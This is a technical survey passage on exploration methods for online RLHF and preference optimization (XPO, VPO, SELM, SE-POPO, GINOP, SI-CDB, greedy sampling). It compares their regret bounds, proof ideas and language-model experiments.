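The theorem assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward range is at most R. It needs two further assumptions about the policy class:

- Policy realizability: Π contains the optimal policy π*_β. Because a policy implies a reward, this amounts to assuming that the class can represent the true reward gaps.
- Bounded density ratios: for every policy in Π and every answer, the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) lies between −V/β and V/β, for some constant V.

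The bound also depends on coverability, the smallest factor by which a single well-chosen data distribution can cover every policy in the class. If μ is a distribution over prompts and answers, and d^π is the distribution that results when policy π answers the prompts, then

$$C_{\rm cov} = \min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{x,y}\;\frac{d^\pi(x,y)}{\mu(x,y)}.$$

Suppose there is one prompt and each of N policies always gives a different answer. The best μ divides its weight equally among the N answers, so the coverability is N. If the policies all give much the same answers in slightly different proportions, the coverability is close to 1. In the example with two answers it is at most 2, since μ can give each answer a weight of one half. If π_ref replaces μ, the same ratio is about 268,000 at β = 0.01, because π_ref gives so little weight to answer a. Earlier guarantees for passive exploration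 depend on the ratio with π_ref.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that XPO returns satisfies

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V+R)\,e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\rm cov}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}},$$

where ≲ hides a numerical constant. For fixed V, the bound doesn't get worse as β shrinks. In the two-answer example, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the number of rounds for which online DPO can fail from 134,000 to about 36 billion, but leaves the bound for XPO unchanged.

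The factor e^(2R) is a serious weakness. With V = R = 1 and a coverability of 2, reaching a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 44,000 duels, ignoring logarithms and the hidden constant. With V = R = 5, it takes about 10^13. Xie and colleagues call an exponential dependence on R "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and note that all earlier guarantees had one. Later work removed this dependence by choosing different pairs to compare.

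The size of the policy class is another obstacle. A network with eight billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that the logarithm of their number is about 89 billion. With this count, the bound is useless until T is well above 89 billion, though finer measures of the class can give smaller numbers. The theorem's choice of α also requires knowing R, V and C_cov in advance.

The theorem covers only answers from the learner's own policies. Half of the answers that judges see come from π_ref, which does not improve, so if regret counted both answers in each duel, it would grow in proportion to T unless π_ref were already optimal. XPO's guarantee is therefore useful when the quality of the final model matters, as in training with paid annotators, but not when users have to read both answers.

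### How the proof works

The closed form makes it possible to write the shortfall of any policy π as an exact sum of two terms:

$$\begin{aligned} J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi) ={}& \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\log\pi(\tilde y|x) - \log\pi^\star_\beta(\tilde y|x)\big] \\ &+ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[f_\pi(y,\tilde y) - (r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y))\big]. \end{aligned}$$

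The first term compares how likely the reference answers are under π and under the optimal policy, and the bonus pushes this term down. The second is the error in π's implied reward gap, averaged over the duels XPO would run with π as the current policy. As in the linear proof, a policy with a large shortfall must either violate optimism or make an error that its next duel tests.

The learner has fitted π_t to past duels, so its errors on them are small. The proof has to show that the next duel usually resembles past ones, and coverability makes this possible. An answer y counts as new until the probabilities that successive policies assign to it add up to at least C_cov·μ(y). By the definition of coverability, no policy assigns y a probability above C_cov·μ(y), so the sum is at most 2C_cov·μ(y) when y stops being new. Since the weights μ(y) sum to 1, the learner generates a new answer at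 most 2C_cov times on average over the whole run.

Once an answer is no longer new, past policies have generated it often enough for errors on it to show up in the data. The ratio of the squared error on the current duel to the total squared error on past duels, summed over T rounds, is at most of order C_cov log T. This bound plays the role of the determinant in the linear proof and the eluder dimension in the general one. The counting argument considers only the answer from each round's current policy, which works because the second answer comes from the same distribution in every round.

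The last step bounds the errors on past duels. By realizability, Π contains π*_β, so the policy XPO selects can't have a higher value of the minimized expression than π*_β does. The bonus term and the squared errors together are therefore at most about log|Π|, apart from random variation. This step also uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert errors in win probability into errors in reward, which introduces e^(2R). Choosing α to balance the bonus against the errors gives the √T rate.

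The exponent 2R comes partly from rough estimates in the proof, which uses the slope of the logistic function at a gap of 2R to allow for policies that imply gaps larger than the true range. Using the slope at R + 1 and treating larger implied gaps separately would give a factor of order e^R instead.

### VPO and SELM

Two other groups published similar bonuses in the same month as XPO. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward function to the duels and adds a bonus that grows with the highest value of J_β that any policy could achieve under that function. Adding a constant to every reward would otherwise increase this bonus without limit, so VPO requires the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy. The bonus then becomes a penalty on the likelihood of the calibration policy's answers. If that policy is π_ref, the penalty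 has the same form as XPO's. Reversing the term's sign makes offline training cautious about answers that the data don't cover.

VPO draws both answers in each duel from the current policy, so its regret bound covers everything the judge sees. Cen and colleagues prove the bound only for linear rewards in d features. It is of order √(dT), up to logarithms, multiplied by a constant that depends on the calibration policy and by a factor of

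$$e^{R + R/(2\beta)}.$$

With R = 1, this factor is about 400 at β = 0.1 and about 10^22 at β = 0.01. The bound is therefore useless for small β, the case for which Xie and colleagues designed XPO. Later work uses lower bounds to study whether the choice of sampler makes such a factor unavoidable.

Cen and colleagues measured regret directly in a simulation with ten options and rewards between 0 and 1. Over 50 runs, a suitable α gave lower regret in the long run than fitting without a bonus, but slightly higher regret in the first 100 rounds. However, with β = 1, each option's probability under the optimal policy differs from its reference probability by at most a factor of e, so no good option can be as hard to find as in Xie and colleagues' example.

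Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, derive much the same bonus for their method, SELM, but use a different training procedure. They split a data set of 61,000 answer pairs into three parts, one for each iteration. For each prompt, the current model writes one new answer, and a small ranking model ranks it together with the prompt's two answers from the data set. The best and worst of the three form the training pair. The bonus lowers the likelihood of the new answers, and the trained model then becomes the reference policy for the next iteration. The KL penalty thus limits how far the model moves in each iteration but no longer penalizes the final model's distance from the original one.

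The first version of the SELM paper had no regret bound. A later version uses the technique of Xie and colleagues to prove a bound of order √T, but for a variant closer to XPO than to the method in the experiments. The bound contains a factor exponential in the largest value of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). XPO's assumption allows this logarithm to be as large as V/β, so, read literally, the SELM bound can still grow exponentially in 1/β.

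| Method | Answers the bonus makes less likely | Answers in a duel | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Reference policy's | One current, one reference | General policy classes, with e^(2R) |
| VPO | Calibration policy's | Two current | Linear rewards, with e^(R + R/(2β)) |
| SELM, as run | Previous iteration's model's | Best and worst of one new and two stored answers | Only a variant closer to XPO |

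### Experiments with language models

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. They ran three iterations, each with a large batch of duels, and compared the result with iterative DPO, the same procedure without the bonus. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed opponent. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores correct for length, because judges tend to favour long answers. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

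| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO, iteration 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| DPO, iteration 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| DPO, iteration 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, iteration 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| XPO, iteration 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| XPO, iteration 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |

XPO scored 2.0 points higher on AlpacaEval and 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. However, Xie and colleagues warn that retraining with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points. Both differences are smaller than that, so the experiment doesn't establish that the bonus helps, though it did no obvious harm in these runs. Another group's model, trained from the same starting point with four times as many generated answers, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. XPO scored lower than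 that model on one benchmark and higher on the other.

During this training, a preference model also based on Llama-3-8B, rather than people, compared the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the method works with human judges, whose preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The procedure also differed from the one in the theorem. Both answers in each duel came from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn against for small β, and the bonus lowered the likelihood of those answers instead of reference answers. With three large batches, the learner could react to new duels only a few times, whereas the theorem's protocol updates the policy after every duel. Xie and colleagues say that the guarantee still holds with larger batches, but a bound that shrinks like 1/√T is weak when T is 3. They also set β to 0.1 and α to zero in the third iteration, so about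 half of XPO's final lead on AlpacaEval appeared after the bonus was switched off. The conference version of *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes its focus as "purely theoretical" and omits the experiment from the main text.

The gains from SELM were of similar size. After three iterations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM scored 34.67 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 33.17 for iterative DPO. On the weaker Zephyr-7B, SELM scored 24.25 and iterative DPO scored 22.19. Zhang and colleagues found that a very small α made SELM behave like DPO, while a large one made it less effective.

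These results date from 2024. Some newer samplers have better guarantees, and later work shows that greedy sampling needs no bonus under some conditions. Bai and colleagues also report higher scores for their count-based method, COPO, than for SELM. COPO adds a bonus of about 1/√N for an answer the learner has seen N times, so rarely seen answers get the largest bonus. They prove a regret bound of order √T for an optimistic method with linear rewards, again with a factor exponential in the reward range. They derive the count bonus from that method for the special case in which every answer has its own separate reward.

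Long answers almost never repeat exactly, so COPO estimates N with a small network. Each time an answer appears, the learner labels it with a fresh list of random +1s and −1s, and the network learns to predict these labels from the language model's internal representation of the answer. If an answer has been seen once, the network can match its label exactly. If it has been seen m times, the network's best prediction is the average of m random labels, whose mean square is about 1/m. A smaller prediction therefore indicates that the learner has seen that answer or similar ones more often.

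COPO scored 35.54 on length-controlled AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 26.91 with Zephyr-7B. The DPO and SELM scores reported alongside are identical to the ones Zhang and colleagues published, which suggests that Bai and colleagues did not rerun these methods. Without the length correction, COPO's final Llama model scored 32.94, below SELM's 34.78. In the last Zephyr iteration, answers became longer and the length-controlled score fell. Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have caused this, because making an answer longer is an easy way to make it new.

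## Which pairs to compare, and the exponential constant in the bounds

XPO's guarantee contains a factor of e^(2R) and VPO's contains e^(R + R/(2β)), so both bounds become useless once the reward range R is moderately large. The exponential factor arises because the result of a duel between a good answer and a bad one is almost certain, so the learner gets little information about how good the better answer is. But the learner chooses its own pairs and can avoid most of these duels. Several algorithms from 2025 and 2026 do this, and their bounds either replace the exponential factor with a power of R or confine it to a term that hardly grows with T.

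### Saturation and the curvature factor

A duel is saturated when one option almost always wins. Suppose the true reward gap between two options is 6, but the learner's fitted gap is 10. The weaker option wins about one duel in 400, while the fitted model predicts about one in 22,000. After 100 duels, the weaker option has probably not won at all. That result is consistent with both gaps, so the error of 4 remains.

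The slope of the logistic function measures this effect. At a reward gap of z, the slope is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is largest at z = 0, where it is 1/4. The curvature factor κ is one over the smallest slope on the reward range:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\sigma'(R)} = e^{R} + 2 + e^{-R}.$$

The constant κ is about 150 for R = 5 and 22,000 for R = 10. An error of 0.001 in an estimated win probability corresponds to an error of 0.004 in the reward gap if the gap is near 0, but 0.15 if it is near 5. Proofs that use the smallest slope for every duel therefore have κ in their bounds.

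Large reward ranges are realistic. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions with a single correct solution. If a judge prefers the correct answer 99.99% of the time, the reward gap is 9.2.

The choice of opponent can greatly change how many duels a learner needs to tell two options apart. Suppose one option has reward 5 and the other has reward 6, and the learner doesn't know which is which. If they duel each other, the better one wins 73% of the time. The average evidence from one duel, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, is 0.46, so five duels give odds of about ten to one. If each option instead duels a third option with reward 0, they win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Only the rare losses distinguish them, so the average evidence per duel is 0.002, and reaching the same odds takes about 1,100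 duels. Against an option with reward 4, which is still worse than both, about 31 duels are enough.

### Two samplers that stall

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that the exponential factors do not come only from loose proofs. They give two examples, each with three answers and no prompt, one for VPO's way of choosing pairs and one for XPO's.

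In the example for VPO, answer a has reward 1, and b and c have reward 0. The reference policy writes each answer a third of the time, while the calibration policy writes a more than half the time. VPO's bonus favours reward functions under which a policy could improve a lot on the calibration policy. If the first duel doesn't include a, which has a probability of 4/9, the data contain no information about a's reward. The bonus is then largest if a has the lowest reward the learner considers possible and b or c has the highest. Under such a reward function, the new policy writes a with probability at most

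$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{R/\beta}},$$

so the next duel is almost certainly between b and c again. That duel reduces the uncertainty about b against c, but the bonus came from the uncertainty about both of them against a.

Li and Yan show that, with probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for e^(R/β)/2 rounds. With R = 1, this is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 243 million at β = 0.05. By the end of that period, regret is at least of order e^(R/(2β)) times √T, so a better proof couldn't remove the factor e^(R/(2β)) from VPO's bound. Their example depends on a calibration policy that favours the best answer, and it wouldn't apply if the calibration policy were the reference policy.

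XPO avoids this mismatch by taking one answer in each duel from the reference policy, but that policy may be a weak opponent. In the second example, a has reward 0, b has reward R and c has reward R − 2. The reference policy produces b and c with probability 1/M each, and a otherwise. For a long time, every duel then compares a with b or c, and a always loses. These results are consistent with b and c both having reward R, so the learner's policy produces them equally often.

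Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, this continues for min(M, e^R/2) rounds, with a shortfall of at least 0.01 in each. The actual shortfall in the example is much larger, about 0.93 at β = 0.1, because half the answers lose 2 units of reward. With R = 10 and M = 20,000, the learner can be stuck for 11,000 rounds, although two duels between b and c would on average give odds of about twenty to one. XPO's theorem implies that on the order of e^(4R) duels are enough for a given shortfall, and the example shows that at least on the order of e^R may be necessary.

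### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan's remedy is to compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, so the opponent changes every round and improves as the policies do. The learner also uses the previous policy as the calibration policy in the bonus from which it derives the current one. The current policy therefore favours answers whose rewards are uncertain relative to those of the previous policy's answers, and the duel tests this difference. POP-BO similarly compares each new design with the one before.

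For A possible answers, the regret of this algorithm is of order

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

times a polynomial in A, R and log T. The exponent is 1/2 at β = 0, 0.505 at β = 0.02 and 0.667 at β = 1. The bound also contains a factor of M^β, where M now measures how much the reference policy can favour a clearly worse answer over a better one. With M = 20,000 and β = 0.1, this factor is only 2.7, whereas in the second example the number of lost rounds grows in proportion to M until it reaches e^R/2. Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm without an exponential factor must have regret that grows faster than √T when β is positive, but they don't prove this.

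The proof covers only a fixed list of answers without prompts, and it treats each answer's reward as a separate unknown. At β = 0, the regret bound is of order

$$\left(A^{3/2}R^{3/2} + A^2R\right)\sqrt{T}.$$

With 100 answers and R = 10, this bound improves on the trivial bound of R per round only after about 170 million rounds, even ignoring the logarithms and the hidden constant. It is useless when the set of answers is everything a language model could write. Li and Yan leave the extension to prompts to future work.

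### SE-POPO replaces the opponent in stages

Chen and colleagues also replace the opponent, but only about R times in total. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs a simpler algorithm, POPO, in stages, each with a fixed policy as the opponent. Like XPO, POPO adds a bonus to the DPO loss, but POPO's bonus is the current policy's average win probability against the opponent, computed from the rewards that the policy implies. XPO's bonus can be very large because it is in units of reward, while a win probability is at most 1.

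POPO's guarantee is also in terms of win probability. It bounds preference regret, which here is how much more often the best policy would beat the opponent than the learner's policy would. Over T rounds, the bound is of order √(dT), up to logarithms, plus a term proportional to βT that is small if β is very small. The proof never converts errors in win probability into errors in reward, so κ doesn't appear in the bound.

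However, low preference regret against a weak opponent doesn't ensure a high reward. If the best answer has reward 10 and the learner's answer has reward 8, their win probabilities against an opponent with reward 0 differ by only 0.0003. Against an opponent with reward 8, they differ by 0.38. Chen and colleagues make this precise in a lemma. Let y* be the best answer, y the learner's answer and y′ the opponent's. If r(y) is at most 1 above r(y′), then

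$$r(y^\star) - r(y) \;\le\; 20R\,\Big[\sigma\big(r(y^\star)-r(y')\big) - \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big].$$

The conversion then introduces a factor proportional to R instead of e^R. The lemma doesn't apply if the learner's answer is far better than the opponent's, but in that case the learner has made a lot of progress and can use its own policy as the next opponent.

SE-POPO does this at the end of each stage. The first opponent is the reference policy, which may be R below the best. If the best answer beats it almost every time and POPO's preference regret is 0.1 per round, then POPO's policy must win about 90% of its duels. For a single pair of answers, this implies a reward gap of at least 2.2. Each stage therefore raises the opponent's reward by at least a constant amount until it is close to the best. After about R stages, the lemma applies to nearly all answers, and the final policy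 is within ε of the best after a total of

$$\frac{d\,R^7 \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

duels, up to logarithmic factors, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. This amounts to R stages of order R⁶ duels each.

For every R ≥ 1, a factor of R⁷ is smaller than the e^(4R) implied by XPO's theorem, but it is still large. At R = 10 it is 10 million, compared with 22,000 for e^R, and it falls below e^R only when R is about 22 or more. The guarantee also covers only the final policy. The first opponents are as bad as the reference policy, so a user who reads both answers in every duel may still incur high regret during training.

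### The linear-preference assumption

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that every candidate's win probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two answers. Rewards that are linear in features generally don't satisfy the second assumption, because the logistic function that converts reward differences into win probabilities is nonlinear.

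The number d in SE-POPO's bound can be far larger than the number of parameters in the reward. For 100 answers to a single prompt, the Bradley–Terry model has 99 free parameters, but a linear model needs at least one feature for each of the 4,950 pairs to represent the win probabilities of all Bradley–Terry models. Removing e^R from the bound is useful only if d doesn't also grow quickly with R. Chen and colleagues state that their results extend beyond linear preferences if a more general measure of complexity replaces d.

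### Experiments with SE-POPO

The full bonus requires new samples from the policy at every training step, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow, so they dropped the part that depends on the policy's own answers. The remaining part lowers the likelihood of the opponent's answers, as in XPO. They prove that the omission has little effect on the bound when β is small.

The experiment trained a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B for three iterations. A reward model based on Llama-3-8B, not people, labeled the pairs. The first two columns of scores are win rates according to that reward model, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 score comes from a different judge.

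| Method, third iteration | Held-out training prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37 | 91.30 | 36.10 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01 | 91.80 | 38.23 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 92.42 | 40.12 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO had the highest score in every comparison, but it led XPO by only 0.3 and 0.6 points with the training judge. Its lead was larger, at 1.9 points, on AlpacaEval 2.0. Chen and colleagues say this type of benchmark offers little insight into practical performance because its judge differs from the one used in training. The 1.9-point lead is also smaller than the 3 to 4 points that Xie and colleagues say win rates can change by with the random seed. On nine academic tests, SE-POPO was best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

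Training roughly doubled the average answer length from 1,182, and the two methods with a bonus produced answers about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues think the bonus causes this difference, because a policy can make the opponent's answers less likely by writing longer ones. They expect the full version of their bonus to counteract this, but could not test it.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent more directly by running iterative DPO without any bonus and taking the second answer from either the current policy or the reference policy. After the third iteration, the win rate against the starting model was 91.24% with the current policy as opponent and 89.44% with the reference policy. The difference in average reward was larger. Between the second and third iterations, average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 with the current policy as opponent,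 and from −4.09 to −2.63 with the reference policy. (The two final values are swapped in the published table, which contradicts the paper's text and main results.) The better results with the current policy are what we would expect from saturation, though this is a single comparison on one model.

### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) adds a measure of uncertainty to POPO's bonus. Its method, DEPO, represents each answer by the language model's internal activations, averaged over the answer and compressed to 512 numbers. The difference between two answers' representations corresponds to x − y in the linear dueling bandit. DEPO adds the width of each pair to the policy's implied reward gap before computing the win probability, so pairs unlike those in past duels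 receive a larger bonus.

DEPO's theorem bounds preference regret with a leading term of order e^(O(R))·d·√T, which includes the exponential factor that POPO had avoided. The factor enters through the confidence radius, which uses the worst slope of the logistic function. A second version of the bound replaces d√T with √(dT/γ), where γ measures how evenly the duels cover all directions in the feature space. This version is never better than the first in its order, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as an improvement for well-covered tasks. They assume that the feature difference of each pair has length at most 1, so its average squared length is also at most 1. It follows that γ is at most 1/d and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

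In the experiments, DEPO scored 41.56 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and POPO scored 40.13 (reported spreads of 0.6 and 0.7). The baselines' scores with the training judge after the first two iterations match those of Chen and colleagues apart from rounding, which suggests that most of the baselines were not new runs. DEPO also improved a seven-billion-parameter coding model. In that experiment, the preferred program in each pair was the one that passed more tests, which is a more reliable label than a reward model's. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with 58.2% and 15.0% for POPO. On hard problems the difference was 0.5 points.

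The version in the experiments replaces the theoretical confidence radius with one that keeps the typical bonus at a constant size, whereas the bonus in the theorem shrinks as data accumulate. The results therefore support directing exploration towards unfamiliar pairs, but they are not evidence for the bound.

### GINOP and SI-CDB

Two algorithms from September 2026 remove κ from the leading term of the regret bound for general classes of reward functions, without assuming linear preferences. They measure regret in reward, counting both options in each comparison. GINOP, by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, works with a fixed set of options. SI-CDB, from *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits* by Zhang and colleagues, also handles contexts.

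GINOP chooses the pair (x, x′) that maximizes

$$\hat r(x) + \hat r(x') + \omega(x,x'),$$

where r̂ is the fitted reward function and ω is the pair's width. An option paired with itself has zero width, so GINOP plays the same option twice only if no other pair offers enough reward and uncertainty to compensate.

SI-CDB first picks the option a with the highest fitted reward. It then chooses an opponent b and a reward function r̃ from the confidence set to maximize

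$$\hat r(b) + 2\Big\{\big[\tilde r(b)-\tilde r(a)\big] - \big[\hat r(b)-\hat r(a)\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term favours good opponents. The second favours opponents whose lead over a could be much larger than the fitted value.

Suppose options L, M and N have fitted rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5. The fitted gap could be off by up to 0.3 in either direction for L and M, 0.6 for L and N, and 0.9 for M and N. The widths cover both directions, so they are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. GINOP adds each pair's width to its two fitted rewards, which gives 4.4 for L and M, 4.7 for L and N, and 5.1 for M and N, so it compares M with N. SI-CDB takes L and adds each other option's fitted reward to its width with L, which gives 2.4 for M and 2.7 for N, so it compares L with N.

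Both proofs rely on the fact that a duel with low regret never falls on the flat part of the logistic function, where the outcome gives little information about the reward gap. The gap between the two options can't exceed the sum of their shortfalls from the best option. If the shortfalls add up to 1, for example, the slope of the logistic function at the true gap is at least 0.197, close to its maximum of 0.25. This argument requires regret to count both options. If regret covered only the better of the two, the learner could compare the best option with a far worse one, which would add no regret but teach it almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that controlling the regret of both options is useful even when only one of them matters.

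Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this connection to show that GINOP's total regret satisfies

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; a + b\sqrt{\text{Regret}(T)}.$$

Here a is of order √T and doesn't contain κ, while b² is proportional to κ and grows slowly with T for simple classes. The second term comes from duels where the slope is below its maximum. Solving the inequality gives regret of order a + b², so κ no longer multiplies √T.

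SI-CDB's proof divides the rounds according to the errors in the estimated reward gaps of the chosen pair. If these errors are at most 1/4, the true and estimated gaps are at most 1, and the proof can use a slope of 0.197. If an error is larger, the proof uses the worst slope. Such rounds are rare because in each, some reward function fits the earlier duels but is clearly wrong about the current one, which can happen only a limited number of times. That number is proportional to κ, but for linear rewards it grows only logarithmically with T.

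### What localized complexity means

Both proofs replace the ordinary eluder dimension because it can grow with κ. Its definition compares any two functions in the class, including functions far from the true one, where the logistic function may have a very different slope. The new measures are localized, which means they are based only on disagreements with the true reward function and account for the logistic function's slope.

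GINOP's measure multiplies each squared error in the reward gap by the slope at the true gap. An error of 2 counts as 1 for a pair with equal rewards, but as only 0.0002 for a pair with a gap of 10. Past duels provide information in nearly the same proportion. If a candidate function is wrong about a gap by e, one duel provides average evidence against it of at least

$$\frac{\sigma'(\text{true gap})\; e^2}{2+|e|}.$$

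The error e is at most 2R, so the weighted error and the evidence differ by at most a factor of order R instead of exp(R). For linear rewards in d features, GINOP's measure is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor.

SI-CDB uses a measure that Bakhtiari and colleagues proposed in 2025, which limits the scale of the errors that count as surprises. For linear rewards, Zhang and colleagues bound this measure only at scales of at most 1/(4κ). At these scales, any candidate that fits the earlier duels must be within one unit of the true gap on each of those duels, and the slope changes by at most a factor of e over that distance.

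Ben Yahmed and colleagues found an error in how Bakhtiari and colleagues applied their own measure. The analysis by Bakhtiari and colleagues requires the fitted reward function to be accurate for every option, but the proof covers only the options the learner had chosen. The number of rounds in which the function isn't accurate for every option could grow in proportion to T. This criticism doesn't seem to apply to SI-CDB, because SI-CDB's regret bound involves only errors on the pairs it chooses.

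### Where κ remains

For linear rewards, both bounds have a √T term without κ and an additional term that contains κ. The table compares them with the bounds for the earlier linear methods at R = 10 and d = 10, ignoring logarithms and numerical constants. A bound is "informative" if it is below the largest possible regret.

| Algorithm | Order of regret | Duels until informative | Duels until the √T term is larger |
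|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier linear methods | κ·d·√T | 490 million | not applicable |
| GINOP | d·√T + κ·d³ | 2.2 million | 5 × 10¹² |
| SI-CDB | d·√(RT) + κ²·d²·R² | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²² |

GINOP's bound is a clear improvement, although it still takes millions of duels to become informative. SI-CDB's bound grows more slowly with T than the earlier ones, but in this example it takes longer to become informative because it contains κ². One factor of κ comes from the worst slope, and the other comes from the small error threshold that Zhang and colleagues use in the linear case so that their estimate of the localized measure applies. A better estimate at larger scales might remove the second factor.

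Neither algorithm is practical for large networks yet. GINOP has to find the pair with the best combination of reward and width, and SI-CDB has to search the confidence set for the best opponent and reward function. Both guarantees assume that the learner solves these problems exactly.

### Are comparisons as efficient as scores?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude from their theorem that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from directly observed rewards. For linear rewards, this is correct for the growth rate of the leading term. GINOP's d√T matches a known lower bound for duels and is also the order of a standard guarantee for scores. As with MR-LPF, most duels end up comparing options with similar rewards, where a duel keeps most of the information in a pair of scores.

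The claim is less accurate for the number of answers a learner needs. Scores don't saturate, so the bound for learning from scores has no term with κ. In the example with R = 10 and d = 10, the κ term in the bound for duels is larger than the √T term for the first five trillion duels. The claim also ignores constant factors, which depend on how noisy the scores would be.

For kernel methods, the leading term of GINOP's bound is of order γ_T√T, because GINOP's localized measure and the logarithm of the class's effective size are both of order γ_T. This is weaker than the best known order for scores, √(γ_T·T). MR-LPF's published bound matches that order with duels. For general reward classes, Ben Yahmed and colleagues say it is hard to assess whether their bound is tight.

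In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 duels, GINOP had lower regret than earlier algorithms for linear, kernel and neural-network rewards, although MR-LPF performed similarly in the kernel case. The theorem can't explain these results because its additional term is too large. The linear test has ten features, so d³ is 1,000, and κ is at least 4, which makes the term at least 4,000, or 2 per duel. GINOP may have had lower regret because its exploration bonuses are smaller, since most of the competing algorithms multiply theirs by κ.

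It is unclear whether the additional term has to contain κ. A learner that starts with poor opponents may need time to find good ones, but SE-POPO's bound for this search, assuming linear preferences, grows as R⁷. An algorithm for general reward classes might therefore achieve a √T leading term with an additional term polynomial in R, but none of these theorems proves this.

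## When sampling without an exploration bonus is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner with no exploration bonus can have regret that grows like log T, far more slowly than √T. XPO and similar methods add a bonus because a policy that only samples may never find a rare good answer. The proof for greedy sampling relies on the KL penalty, which limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. How much this helps depends on the KL weight β.

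### Why plain sampling explores

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Wu and colleagues assume, then

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta},$$

whatever the true rewards are. With β = 1, an answer that the reference policy writes 1% of the time has a probability between 0.37% and 2.7% under every policy that could be optimal. The learner never stops trying this answer, and it never needs to write it often.

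In an ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, the best policy always plays the best option. A learner that simply follows its current estimates may abandon that option after a few unlucky duels.

### Why the loss is quadratic

The penalty also reduces the loss from estimation errors. Suppose two answers differ by 0.1 in reward, and the learner's estimate of that gap is off by slightly more than 0.1. Without the penalty, the learner may write the worse answer every time and lose 0.1 per round, so the loss can be about as large as the error.

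With the penalty, a small error in the estimated rewards changes the policy only slightly. The objective is flat near its maximum, so this lowers it very little. Suppose the reference policy produces each of two answers half the time, β is 1, and the true reward gap is 0.5. The optimal policy produces the better answer 62% of the time. A learner that estimates the gap as 0.7 produces it 67% of the time, and its objective is 0.0045 below the maximum. With an estimate of 0.6, the shortfall is 0.0012, so halving the error cuts it to about a quarter.

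In general, if π̂ is the optimal policy for the estimated reward r̂,

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac1\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi'}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)^2\Big],$$

where π′ is the optimal policy for some weighted average of r and r̂. The proof moves the reward function gradually from r to r̂ and follows the shortfall along the way. The shortfall's rate of increase is zero at the start, where the policy is optimal, which is why no term proportional to the error appears. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the policy, so the learner needs accurate reward gaps only.

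Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t. If the loss in each round is proportional to the error, the total loss grows like 2√T, which is 2,000 after a million rounds. If the loss is proportional to the squared error, the total grows like the sum of 1/t, which is roughly log T, or about 14 after a million rounds.

### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

Wu and colleagues' algorithm repeats three steps:

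1. Draw a prompt. The current policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other.
2. Ask the judge which answer is better, and refit the reward function to all duels so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Use the optimal policy for the fitted reward function in the next round.

The algorithm is greedy because it treats the fitted rewards as correct. It samples like XPO with the bonus weight α set to zero, and it does not need to search a confidence set.

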